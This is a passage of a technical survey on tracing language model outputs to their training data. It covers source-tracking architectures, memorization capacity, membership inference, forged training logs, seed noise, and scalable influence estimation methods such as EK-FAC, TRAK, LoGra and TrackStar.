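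In PRISM, the ten passages would probably be associated with the same prototypes. A developer could weaken those prototypes without knowing which document shaped them. That helps with suppressing a behavior but not with dividing a payment. Ley and colleagues don't try to prevent documents from sharing prototypes, since useful ideas are often shared. They hope future versions will keep distinct sources traceable and account separately for text that many documents share.

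DebugLM would produce something like shares. If six of the documents were in one dataset and four in another, and nothing in the text distinguished them, the model would minimize its loss by predicting the first dataset's tag with 60% probability and the second's with 40%. These shares would reflect only how often the fact appeared with each tag, so copying would inflate them, as it does Shapley values. The finest division that Mo and colleagues tested had 199 author tags for TOFU, and they leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

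Steerling's search could return all ten passages. That may be the most useful answer for a reader who wants to see where the fact appears, but it doesn't show how much each passage contributed.

Some designs that Ley and colleagues cite give each source its own parameters. This would permit an exact removal test, in which a developer switches off one source and sees what changes. If another source taught the same fact, though, nothing would change. Better design can supply missing records and make the calculation practical, but it can't trace an output to a single source if the data contains ten.

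### What traceability costs

PRISM allows the cleanest comparison with ordinary models because Ley and colleagues trained both on the same 10 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven standard tests of reading, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Training text | Parameters | Ordinary model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.2% | 44.9% |
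| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The tie in the fourth row came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer active at a time, so it may be less encouraging than it looks. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach the accuracy that the ordinary model had after 10 billion. At 1.6 billion parameters, the architecture added only 1.7% more parameters and slowed training by less than 3%. The larger drawback may be the extra data the model needs, and two comparisons at this size aren't enough to tell whether that need shrinks as models grow.

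Madsen and colleagues are more confident about scale. They trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance scaled, with no penalty that grew with size. From the smaller models, they predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. Before instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six, while five other models scored between 27.9% and 55.4%.

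Madsen and colleagues point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so these gaps can't be attributed to the design alone. Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a tenth of the number in the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The concept module's overhead is separate from that of tracing training data, which mostly requires an index, which takes up about 808 gigabytes for the pretraining data.

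DebugLM's models gave better answers than models with the same training but no tags. Average scores on the five datasets were 73% with tags and 61% without for Llama-3-8B, and 85% with tags and 53% without for Qwen-3-8B. Part of the gain may come from training on each example in several versions. Both models were also capable before the tagged training began, so the experiment doesn't show what drawbacks tagging all the pretraining data would have.

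These designs offer little help with models that already exist. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to a finished model and trained it further, the prototypes scored at most 0.47 for similarity to real training passages, compared with 0.99 for a PRISM model trained from scratch. DebugLM can't recover the sources of anything a model learned before tagging began. A search like Steerling's could probably work with an ordinary finished model, but only for someone who has the training data to index.

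## How much a trained model retains about one example

Few developers have built models that record their sources. An investigator with an ordinary model and no record of its training has little to work with except the weights. How much they can learn about a training document depends on how much information about it remains in the weights, and information theory limits that amount.

### Counting what the weights contain

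Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random choice among 1,024 documents has an entropy of 10 bits. If X is the training data, W the finished weights and H the entropy, the mutual information between the data and the weights is

I(X; W) = H(X) − H(X | W),

where H(X | W) is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who has the weights. Mutual information is therefore the number of bits by which the weights reduce that uncertainty.

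Much of this information isn't about any particular document. A model can complete "17 + 25 =" correctly without having trained on that sum, because it has learned to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, call this kind of information generalization. They separate it from unintended memorization, which is the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond what it holds about the general distribution of such data. If G is a full description of the general distribution, then

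unintended memorization of X = H(X | G) − H(X | G, W).

This quantity is about the training data, while the information loss in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* is about the uncertainty of a prediction.

Morris and colleagues give a limit for n examples drawn independently from the same distribution. With M for unintended memorization, it is

M(X₁) + M(X₂) + … + M(Xₙ) ≤ M(X) ≤ H(W).

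The weights can't hold more information about the training data than they contain in total, so M(X) is at most H(W). If the examples are independent, the amounts of information held about each one add up to at most M(X), because the examples share no information that could be counted twice. The sum can be much smaller than M(X). Suppose the training data is two fair coin flips, and the model stores only whether they matched. The model then holds one bit about the pair but none about either flip alone.

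The limit on the sum fails if the examples aren't independent. A model trained on ten copies of an unusual letter can store the letter once and hold information about all ten copies, so adding up the ten amounts counts the same bits ten times. Real training data contains many near-copies, so only the limit on the dataset as a whole is reliable.

### Measuring capacity

Morris and colleagues measure memorization by treating the model as a text compressor. If the model gives a text probability p, a standard coding method can encode the text in about −log₂ p bits. Training on a text usually shortens its code. Unintended memorization is the part of that reduction that a good general model of such texts wouldn't provide.

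Nobody knows the exact distribution of real text, so Morris and colleagues first used random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. If a sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using a trained model, the model has memorized the other 604.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of random data. The total number of memorized bits rose with the amount of data and then leveled off at the model's capacity, the most information about its training data that it can store. Capacity averaged 3.5 bits per parameter when each parameter was stored in 16 bits and 3.8 when each was stored in 32, so doubling the storage added only 9%. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter.

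Later estimates are similar or lower. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-sequence test on a model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights. Small adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that memorized random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter.

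Earlier studies found that the number of parameters a model needs to memorize facts grows in proportion to the number of facts. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest models that could memorize a set of random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. They found that the width of the model needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The model that memorized their largest set, 49,920 facts, needed only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for each entity and relation and made up 99% of the model. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 150 for each of the 4,617 parameters, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so the embedding table must store most of the information. Counting every parameter, the larger models stored 2.04 to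 2.19 bits each, so the disagreement with earlier studies matters less than it may seem.

These figures measure how much models stored after training, so a better training method might let a model store more. The hard limit is the number of bits in the weights, which is 16 per parameter at 16-bit precision.

### Two bits per document

The following calculation is only an illustration. A model with 8 billion parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter can store

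(8 × 10⁹) × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits.

If a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 30 billion bits about its training data, it has an average of about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, or about 2 bits per 1,000-token document. Two bits are enough to distinguish four possibilities. Even if training could use all 16 bits of every parameter, the average would be only 8.5 bits per document.

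The calculation applies a figure from models with at most 20 million parameters to a model 400 times as large. It also assumes that the documents are independent and that memorization takes up the model's whole capacity. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models began to generalize once the training data exceeded their capacity, and they memorized less about each example. One explanation the researchers mention is that a model without room to store examples separately has to save space by storing what they share.

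### Naming one source among 15 billion

How much evidence it takes to identify a source is a separate question. Suppose that exactly one of N documents is the source of an output, and that each is equally likely at the start. Let S be the source and E all the evidence an investigator has. If the investigator names the right document with probability 1 − e, Fano's inequality requires

I(S; E) ≥ (1 − e) × log₂ N − 1.

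Fifteen trillion tokens make 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and log₂ of 15 billion is about 33.8. To be right 90% of the time, the investigator would need at least 0.9 × 33.8 − 1, or about 29 bits. A sharper form of the inequality gives 30 bits. This is also an illustration, since no real investigation starts with 15 billion equally likely documents.

The gap between 2 bits and 29 does not make tracing impossible. The 2 bits are the average amount of information the weights hold about a document's contents. The 29 bits are the information needed to identify the source document, and they need not come from the weights. If an output reproduces a sentence that occurs in only one of the 15 billion documents, someone who has the documents can find it with a text search. If they already know that the source is one of 1,000 documents, the minimum from Fano's inequality falls to 8 bits.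 The weights could also hold 29 bits about each of nearly a billion documents, as long as they held almost nothing about the other 14 billion.

Fano's inequality also assumes a single source. If the model learned the same fact from ten documents, no amount of evidence can identify one of them as the source.

### Recent, repeated and rare examples

Models don't divide their capacity evenly among training examples. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured what a single document adds by repeating the middle stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters. This stage covers 50 billion tokens and follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for kind, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data.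 For comparison, they used a run released by the original developer, which had the same seed and the same data except for the inserted documents.

For documents that the model trained on exactly once, the inserted document's log-probability rose by 0.0221 nats per token more than its partner's, or about 32 bits per 1,000 tokens. A model of this size would store only about 0.9 bits per 1,000 tokens if it spread its capacity evenly over all its training data.

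These figures are compatible because the inserted documents came late in training. At the higher rate, 50 billion tokens would take up 1.6 billion bits, less than half of the model's capacity, but 4 trillion tokens would take up 35 times its capacity. The model must therefore lose most of what older documents added. Banaei and colleagues saw this loss even within the middle stage, where documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage, about 20,000 steps later.

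Repetition has a large effect. For scientific papers, the gain grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32 copies, where it was about 1,000 bits per 1,000 tokens.

How much a model retains also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of a training set. With ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers, it stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it stored none. GRPO rewards good answers among those the model itself generates, and the model rarely or never generated the secrets.

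Rare examples can also take up a lot of capacity because accurate predictions may depend on them. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) proves that when rare groups together make up a substantial part of the data, an algorithm must fit the single training examples of such groups to reach the best possible accuracy. For example, a training set of bird photographs might include many species with only one photograph each. An algorithm can't infer the name of such a species from the other photographs, so unless it memorizes that one label, it will get later photographs of the species wrong.

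In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021), Gavin Brown and colleagues constructed prediction tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must store nearly all the information in a large part of its training set, including details that turn out to be irrelevant. With only one example from a group, an algorithm can't determine which details later examples will share, so it has to keep them all. The theorem covers only these specially designed tasks and doesn't establish how much training data a language model has to memorize.

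Language models can't keep every rare fact. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, larger ones answered more of the questions, and newer models showed no significant advantage over older ones of the same size. When asked about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name their field and one real piece of their work. Rarity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a document leaves a strong trace in the weights or almost none.

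### Can anyone tell that a document was in the training set?

Membership inference tests whether a training example left a detectable trace in the model. Researchers often measure its success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training example a higher score than a randomly chosen example from outside the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* to test how well a strong method can do. Their method, LiRA, trains reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so about half of them see any given example. It then checks whether the tested model's loss on that example looks more like the loss of the models trained with it or without it. They used 128 reference models for each test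 and trained every model for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size and don't have a firm explanation for the differences. But when they kept the training set at 8.3 million examples, the method worked better on larger models. When they instead kept the model at 140 million parameters and varied the data from 50,000 to 10 million examples, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million and was below 0.7 at both extremes. Repetition also improved the results. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

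The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 in these tests. Morris and colleagues predict that a simpler method, which uses only the model's loss on an example, does no better than guessing above about 100 tokens per parameter. They checked their predictions for smaller datasets on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They measured the F1 score, which combines how many of the training examples a method finds with how often it is right when it labels an example as one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the method scored 0.96 with 19 million training examples, 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million.

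A model's weights may contain evidence that a simple method misses. Banaei and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. Methods that used only this model reached an AUC of at most 0.566, but comparing it with the run trained without the inserted documents raised the AUC to 0.767. An outsider wouldn't have such a close comparison model, and using the public checkpoint from before the middle stage of training instead gave an AUC of 0.603.

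Even 0.767 is too low for accusing a developer of using a particular document. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents outside the training set, the comparison found 3.8% of those inside it. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that such results should take into account how common members are among the documents tested. If a fraction p are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

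precision = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f),

where t is the share of members flagged and f the share of non-members flagged. With p at 10%, the precision here is only 30%. Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95%, which would require a method to flag members 171 times as often as non-members. The ratio here is 3.8.

An average gain of 32 bits per 1,000 tokens isn't enough to tell whether a model trained on a particular document, because the gain varies so much between documents. The difference in gain between paired documents had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token, larger than its average of 0.0221. Even scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training set gained 0.0421 nats per token, presumably because the model had trained on similar papers. A high gain on a paper could therefore mean that the model trained on that paper or only on others like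 it.

Some documents are much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the comparison found 52% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repeated papers were also easier to find:

| Copies in training | Gain in bits per 1,000 tokens | Papers detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 6% |
| 2 | 57 | 14% |
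| 4 | 116 | 41% |
| 8 | 230 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies. Pooling documents also makes training easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. This again assumes a comparison model of the kind outsiders lack, and similar documents known to be outside the training set. With the public checkpoint, outsiders would need 87 pairs.

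Detecting that a document was in the training data also doesn't show that a particular output came from it. In one of Hayes and colleagues' tests, 713 of the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be members were in the training data. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, a 90% chance of producing those tokens would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

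### Different data, nearly the same weights

Even a perfect copy of the weights may not determine which data produced them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* by forging, or finding different training data that leads to nearly the same weights. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In the model that predicts one number for every input, a batch of 4 and 8 has exactly the same effect as a batch of 5 and 7.

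To forge a training history without a particular example, someone replaces every batch in the original run that included it. For each replacement, they draw many random batches from the rest of the data and choose the one whose average gradient is closest to the original batch's. The resulting log of saved weights and batches omits the example. An inspector who replays the log will find small discrepancies, but must allow for some because different hardware rounds numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove that a model has forgotten an example by pointing to its weights.

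The same technique can be used to dispute an accusation based on membership inference. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, produced acceptable forged logs for at least 98.8% of the training digits in MNIST and 87.8% of the training photographs in CIFAR-10. They couldn't do it for outliers, which have too few similar images to replace them, so accusations about unusual examples are harder to dispute this way.

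Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reply that suitable substitutes are extremely rare. They consider all the examples whose gradient differs from a target gradient by at most ε. For linear regression and networks with one layer, the volume of this set shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For a broader class of models, they prove that it is at most of order

ε^((d − r)/2),

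where d is the number of values in an example and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the example hardly changes its gradient. If ε is 0.01 and d − r is 20, this is 10⁻²⁰. Someone drawing natural examples at random would almost never find a substitute, and specially constructed ones should look unusual enough for an inspector to notice.

The proof requires a sufficiently smooth loss, a small ε, and data that isn't concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible examples. The last condition is doubtful for natural images, which make up a very small part of all possible arrangements of pixels. It is also unclear how to apply a result about volume to text, which consists of separate tokens. The proof doesn't rule out the forged logs for MNIST and CIFAR-10, because those only had to match within a tolerance and there are about 10³¹² ways to choose a batch of 100 images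 from 50,000.

Dixit and colleagues' result is most useful to an inspector who has a training log and can check its steps. Someone with only the final weights has no steps to check, and the weights hold too little information to identify the full training dataset. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can have at most 2 to the power of 128 billion different sets of weights. If ordinary text allowed just one bit of choice per token, there would be 2 to the power of 15 trillion possible datasets of 15 trillion tokens. Even with the code and seeds fixed, huge numbers of different datasets must therefore produce exactly the same model.

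### Weights alone and weights with records

A model can store only a limited amount of information, so most documents in a very large training set can leave only a small trace in its weights. An investigator who has only the weights may still find clear evidence of a document that the model trained on many times or reproduces word for word. For a typical document, they would have to detect a small change in the output's probability without knowing what that probability would have been otherwise. They also can't reconstruct the training set from the weights, so they can't work out the effect of removing a document they have never seen.

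These limits don't apply to someone who has the full training records and can rerun training. That person already has the documents and knows which dataset produced the weights, so they don't need to recover either from the weights. If they can reproduce the run exactly, they can retrain without any given document and compare the result with the original model, even if the original retained less than one bit about that document. The records supply all the evidence that Fano's inequality requires, provided the question has a single answer.

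Authors who want to know how their work affected a commercial model usually have no such records. What they can find out depends largely on what the developer discloses, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

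## Whether one example's effect exceeds training randomness

An investigator who retrains a model without a document to see how the output changes may get a different answer with a different seed. The one-parameter model illustrates this. If it again starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each of the examples 2, 4 and 9 in turn, the only randomness is their order. Deleting the 2 has a different effect depending on the order:

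| Order | Prediction with the 2 | Prediction without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 5.75 | 5.5 | −0.25 |
| 2, 9, 4 | 4.5 | 4.25 | −0.25 |
| 4, 2, 9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 9, 2, 4 | 3.625 | 4.25 | +0.625 |
| 9, 4, 2 | 3.125 | 4.25 | +1.125 |
| 4, 9, 2 | 3.75 | 5.5 | +1.75 |

Deleting the 2, the smallest number, raises the prediction by 0.5 on average, as one might expect. But it lowers the prediction in two of the six orders and leaves it unchanged in another.

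Ilyas and Engstrom want to explain one particular model, so for them the right answer is the row for the order that training actually used. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) argue in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that attribution is reliable only for predictions that certain examples influence consistently across seeds. On that view, an effect that vanishes or reverses under another seed is a property of the run rather than the data. How often the two views conflict depends on how large one example's effect is compared with the variation between runs.

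### How large one example's effect can be

After replacing the network with a linear model, TRAK compresses the examples' gradients by random projection and applies a formula for leaving out one example. To find out when this works, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, first worked out how large the true leave-one-out effects can be. For n training examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

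effect on any query ≤ (signal strength)² / n,

effect on an unrelated query ≤ (signal strength) / n.

Signal strength is the length of the vector of true parameters that generated the data, and an unrelated query is one drawn independently of the training set. With a signal strength of 10 and a million examples, the limit is about 1 in 10,000 for any query and 1 in 100,000 for an unrelated one. The limit for any query can't be much lower, because an example's effect on the model's prediction for that same example is at least a constant times (signal strength)² / n. As a query's correlation with the example falls, the effect shrinks roughly in proportion, until it reaches the level for unrelated queries.

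The gap also appeared in a simulation with a three-class classifier that had 200 parameters. An example's effect on its own prediction was larger than 0.11 in 95% of cases, while effects on unrelated queries were smaller than 0.067 in 95% of cases. TRAK's scores separated the two groups when the projection reduced the gradients to half as many dimensions, but the groups overlapped when it reduced them to a quarter as many.

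The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from a model of the same form as the one being trained, that extreme inputs are rare, that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and that there are fewer parameters than examples. Web text doesn't meet the first condition because it contains many near-copies. The theory also compares exact best fits, so it leaves out training randomness. It shows how quickly one example's effect shrinks as the dataset grows, but not whether the randomness shrinks too.

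### Effects and noise in small classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues measured both. They trained image classifiers on only 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, few enough that they could leave out each image in turn. For each version of the training set they trained ten models and kept the last five checkpoints of each. Then, for every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the change in loss stood out from the variation between models. These are the average p-values for a small convolutional network:

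| What varied between runs | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Only the composition of batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Only one of the four average p-values is below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually require. The averages are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5, so the average of 0.692 suggests that the test was not well calibrated, perhaps because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other.

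More complex models were noisier. On the digits, with only the batches varying, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for the three-layer one. The average was 0.786 for a vision transformer with an adapter, although the adapter had about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network. Most experiments still included a few pairs with a clear and consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those.

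An attribution method can give an example a stable score even when the example's true effect varies between training runs. Grad-Cos, one of the methods tested, compares the directions of two examples' gradients. On the digits, with different starting parameters, its scores had an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effects averaged 0.331. Someone who reran only the attribution method would have trusted effects that retraining couldn't confirm.

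Noise hid many of these effects even though the datasets were tiny and each image was a much larger share of the data than one document among billions.

### Attribution to a distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the randomness as part of what attribution should explain. Training on one dataset can produce many models, some more likely than others, and removing an example changes how likely each one is. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the query's distribution with the example and its distribution without it. This difference can be measured between the means, the variances, or the whole distributions. To compare whole distributions, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

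Suppose every model trained with a certain document gives "Hawaii" a probability of 60%. Without the document, half the models give it 40% and half give it 80%. The document doesn't change the average probability, but it makes the probability much more predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found similar cases in a small regression task, where removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the models disagree sharply. They also used their method to find handwritten digits whose removal was predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

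An example's effect can reverse between seeds and still be a property of the data. In the table of six orders, the sign of the change depends on the order, but the full set of changes and their average of 0.5 depend only on the three numbers and the training procedure.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reinterpret earlier findings that influence functions are bad at predicting the results of leaving out one example. They write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Even a perfect prediction of the average effect will match a single noisy retraining poorly. They prove that, under certain conditions, the derivative through the training run approaches the influence function as training gets longer, except in directions where the loss is flat. The conditions include shrinking step sizes and convergence to a local minimum, but do not require a single best fit. An investigator could therefore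 train several models and use influence functions to estimate how each would change without the example. This would approximate the distribution of models trained without it, with no retraining, but checking that estimate for one example is much harder.

### How many retrainings it takes

Suppose an investigator trains R models with a document and R without it, using a new seed each time. Let d be the true difference between the average outputs, and s the standard deviation between runs on the same data. The measured difference has a standard error of s × √(2/R). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 is the significance threshold and 0.84 is the margin for 80% power. This gives

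R ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16 × (s/d)².

If the effect is as large as the standard deviation between runs, 16 models in each group (15.7 before rounding) are enough to detect it. If the effect is a hundredth as large, each group needs 10,000 times as many, or about 157,000. At 50 hours per run, as in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, training one group's models one after another would take almost 900 years.

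That number of models is for testing a single document chosen in advance. If the investigator tests 1,000 documents that have no effect, about 50 will pass the 5% threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides that threshold by 1,000, which raises the requirement to about 480,000 models per group. Each document also needs its own group of models trained without it.

### Measurements on language models

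In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured training noise by training models on 300 or 400 random halves of a dataset, with 20 to 40 seeds for each half. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance between halves. A ratio above 1 means that the seed mattered more than the choice of data.

| Model and training data | Examples in the full set | Median noise ratio | Rough number of runs per group for one typical example |
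|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, photographs | 50,000 | 3.43 | 686,000 |
| BERT, question-answering text | 50,000 | 0.19 | 38,000 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 4,656 | 0.39 | 7,300 |

The last column isn't a measurement by Vary and colleagues. It assumes that the examples' effects simply add up, in which case a typical single effect is 2/√n times the standard deviation between halves. Putting this into the formula for R gives

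R ≈ 4 × n × noise ratio.

The effect of one typical example is far smaller than the noise, even where which half of the training data is used matters more than the seed, as it did for both language models. But detecting an effect ten times the typical size takes only a hundredth as many runs, or about 73 per group for GPT-2.

Training on random halves of the data also lets researchers test every example with the same models, by comparing the runs that included it with those that didn't. The other examples also differ between runs, which adds variation and raises the number of runs needed for GPT-2 to about 26,000 with the example and 26,000 without it. But those 52,000 runs would cover all 4,656 examples, while testing each one separately would take about 34 million runs. Neither total includes a correction for testing many examples.

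Vary and colleagues only fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, so their low noise ratios may not apply to pretraining. Hayes and colleagues trained language models from scratch. For their model with 140 million parameters, they calculated how often the membership test correctly identified each training example across different runs. For many examples, the average was close to 50%, no better than guessing. The standard deviation averaged 14 percentage points, so the result for the same example could change with the random seed. The test measures an example's effect on the model's loss for that same text, which is where the theory by Tong and colleagues predicts the largest effect, so effects on other outputs should usually be harder to detect.

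Hayes and colleagues also found that examples used late in training were easier to identify. Since the random seed determines the data order, it partly determines which examples are easier to identify.

### What a fixed seed buys and gives up

Fixing the seed reduces the variation between runs, s, to zero, so retraining once without a document gives the document's exact effect on that run, however small.

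Shared seeds can also help someone who wants the average effect. If each model trained with the document has a partner trained without it on the same seed, any variation the two share cancels out. With r as the correlation between partners' outputs, the number of pairs needed is

R ≈ 16 × (1 − r) × (s/d)².

A correlation of 0.99 would reduce the number of pairs needed from 157,000 to 1,570. Vary and colleagues used shared seeds for GPT-2. They subtracted each seed's average effect before calculating the noise ratio, so the ratio might have been higher with independent seeds.

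The saving depends on the two runs staying similar, and they may not. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same data order and all other randomness fixed, but slightly changed the weights of one network in each pair. In an image classifier, changing a single weight at the start made the two networks end up substantially different. Kwok and colleagues tested this by blending the weights of the finished networks, which produced a model with a much higher loss than either. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but didn't eliminate the early sensitivity.

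Fine-tuning was generally more stable, which fits the low noise ratios for BERT and GPT-2. But more pretraining didn't always increase stability. On some tasks, the BERT models with the most pretraining were the most sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning, and Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo on math problems.

Removing a document from an early batch changes many weights slightly, so it could set off the same kind of divergence. The output would then depend on the document in that run, but it might depend just as much on the starting value of one weight. The leave-one-out effect would be exact but reveal little about what the model learned from the document. The smoother training that MAGIC requires seems to reduce this risk, at least in short runs. For an ordinary run, an investigator could repeat training several times with the same seed, each time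 replacing the document with a different unrelated one of the same length. If the output changed by about the same amount each time, and in no consistent direction, the original document's content probably didn't cause the effect.

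## How influence estimates perform as models and datasets grow

An investigator who can't retrain a model thousands of times has to estimate a document's effect from the existing model. As models and datasets grow, the estimate can require too much computation, and it can also become less accurate. More hardware solves the computation problem but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian in the influence function would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the gradient of one example takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The main shortcuts shrink the Hessian, the gradients, or both.

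### Approximating the curvature

EK-FAC approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own matrix. Within a layer, an example's gradient comes from multiplying the layer's inputs by the gradients at its output. EK-FAC therefore records how the inputs vary together and how the output gradients vary together, and combines these two tables to estimate the layer's curvature. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million parameters, so its part of the Hessian would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two tables have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction.

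In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues point out that this study and similar ones searched only a small sample of the training data, for fewer than 100 outputs.

EK-FAC doesn't reduce the size of the training gradients. At 16 gigabytes each, they are too large to save, so the investigator has to recompute them for every new batch of queries. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimated that tracing 256 outputs of Llama-3-8B to a billion tokens of text this way would take 11,300 hours on an A100, a common data-center chip.

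### Compressing the gradients

TRAK compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, each of which is a random mixture of the original entries. If P is the matrix that does the mixing, then, apart from the sign,

influence of z on q ≈ (P∇L(q))ᵀ · (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ · (P∇L(z)).

Randomly mixing each gradient's numbers into a shorter list roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, so an investigator can go through the training data once, store the short lists, and compare each new query with them. But compressing a gradient from 8 billion numbers to 4,096 would take a mixing matrix of 128 terabytes.

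Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, compresses a layer's inputs and its output gradients separately, then multiplies them. This reduces the matrices to about 1 gigabyte and avoids computing the full gradient. On Llama-3-8B, LoGra compared documents with queries almost 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. In tests on small models with up to 1,800 retrainings, it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than the other methods.

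### Correcting for outliers

TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues used on their 8-billion-parameter model, adds several corrections to compressed gradients. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimizer has already recorded, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't dominate. Its correction for curvature also gives less weight to whatever all the queries share, such as the wording of the question. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1. Without this step, long and irrelevant passages tend to rank highly because their gradients are large.

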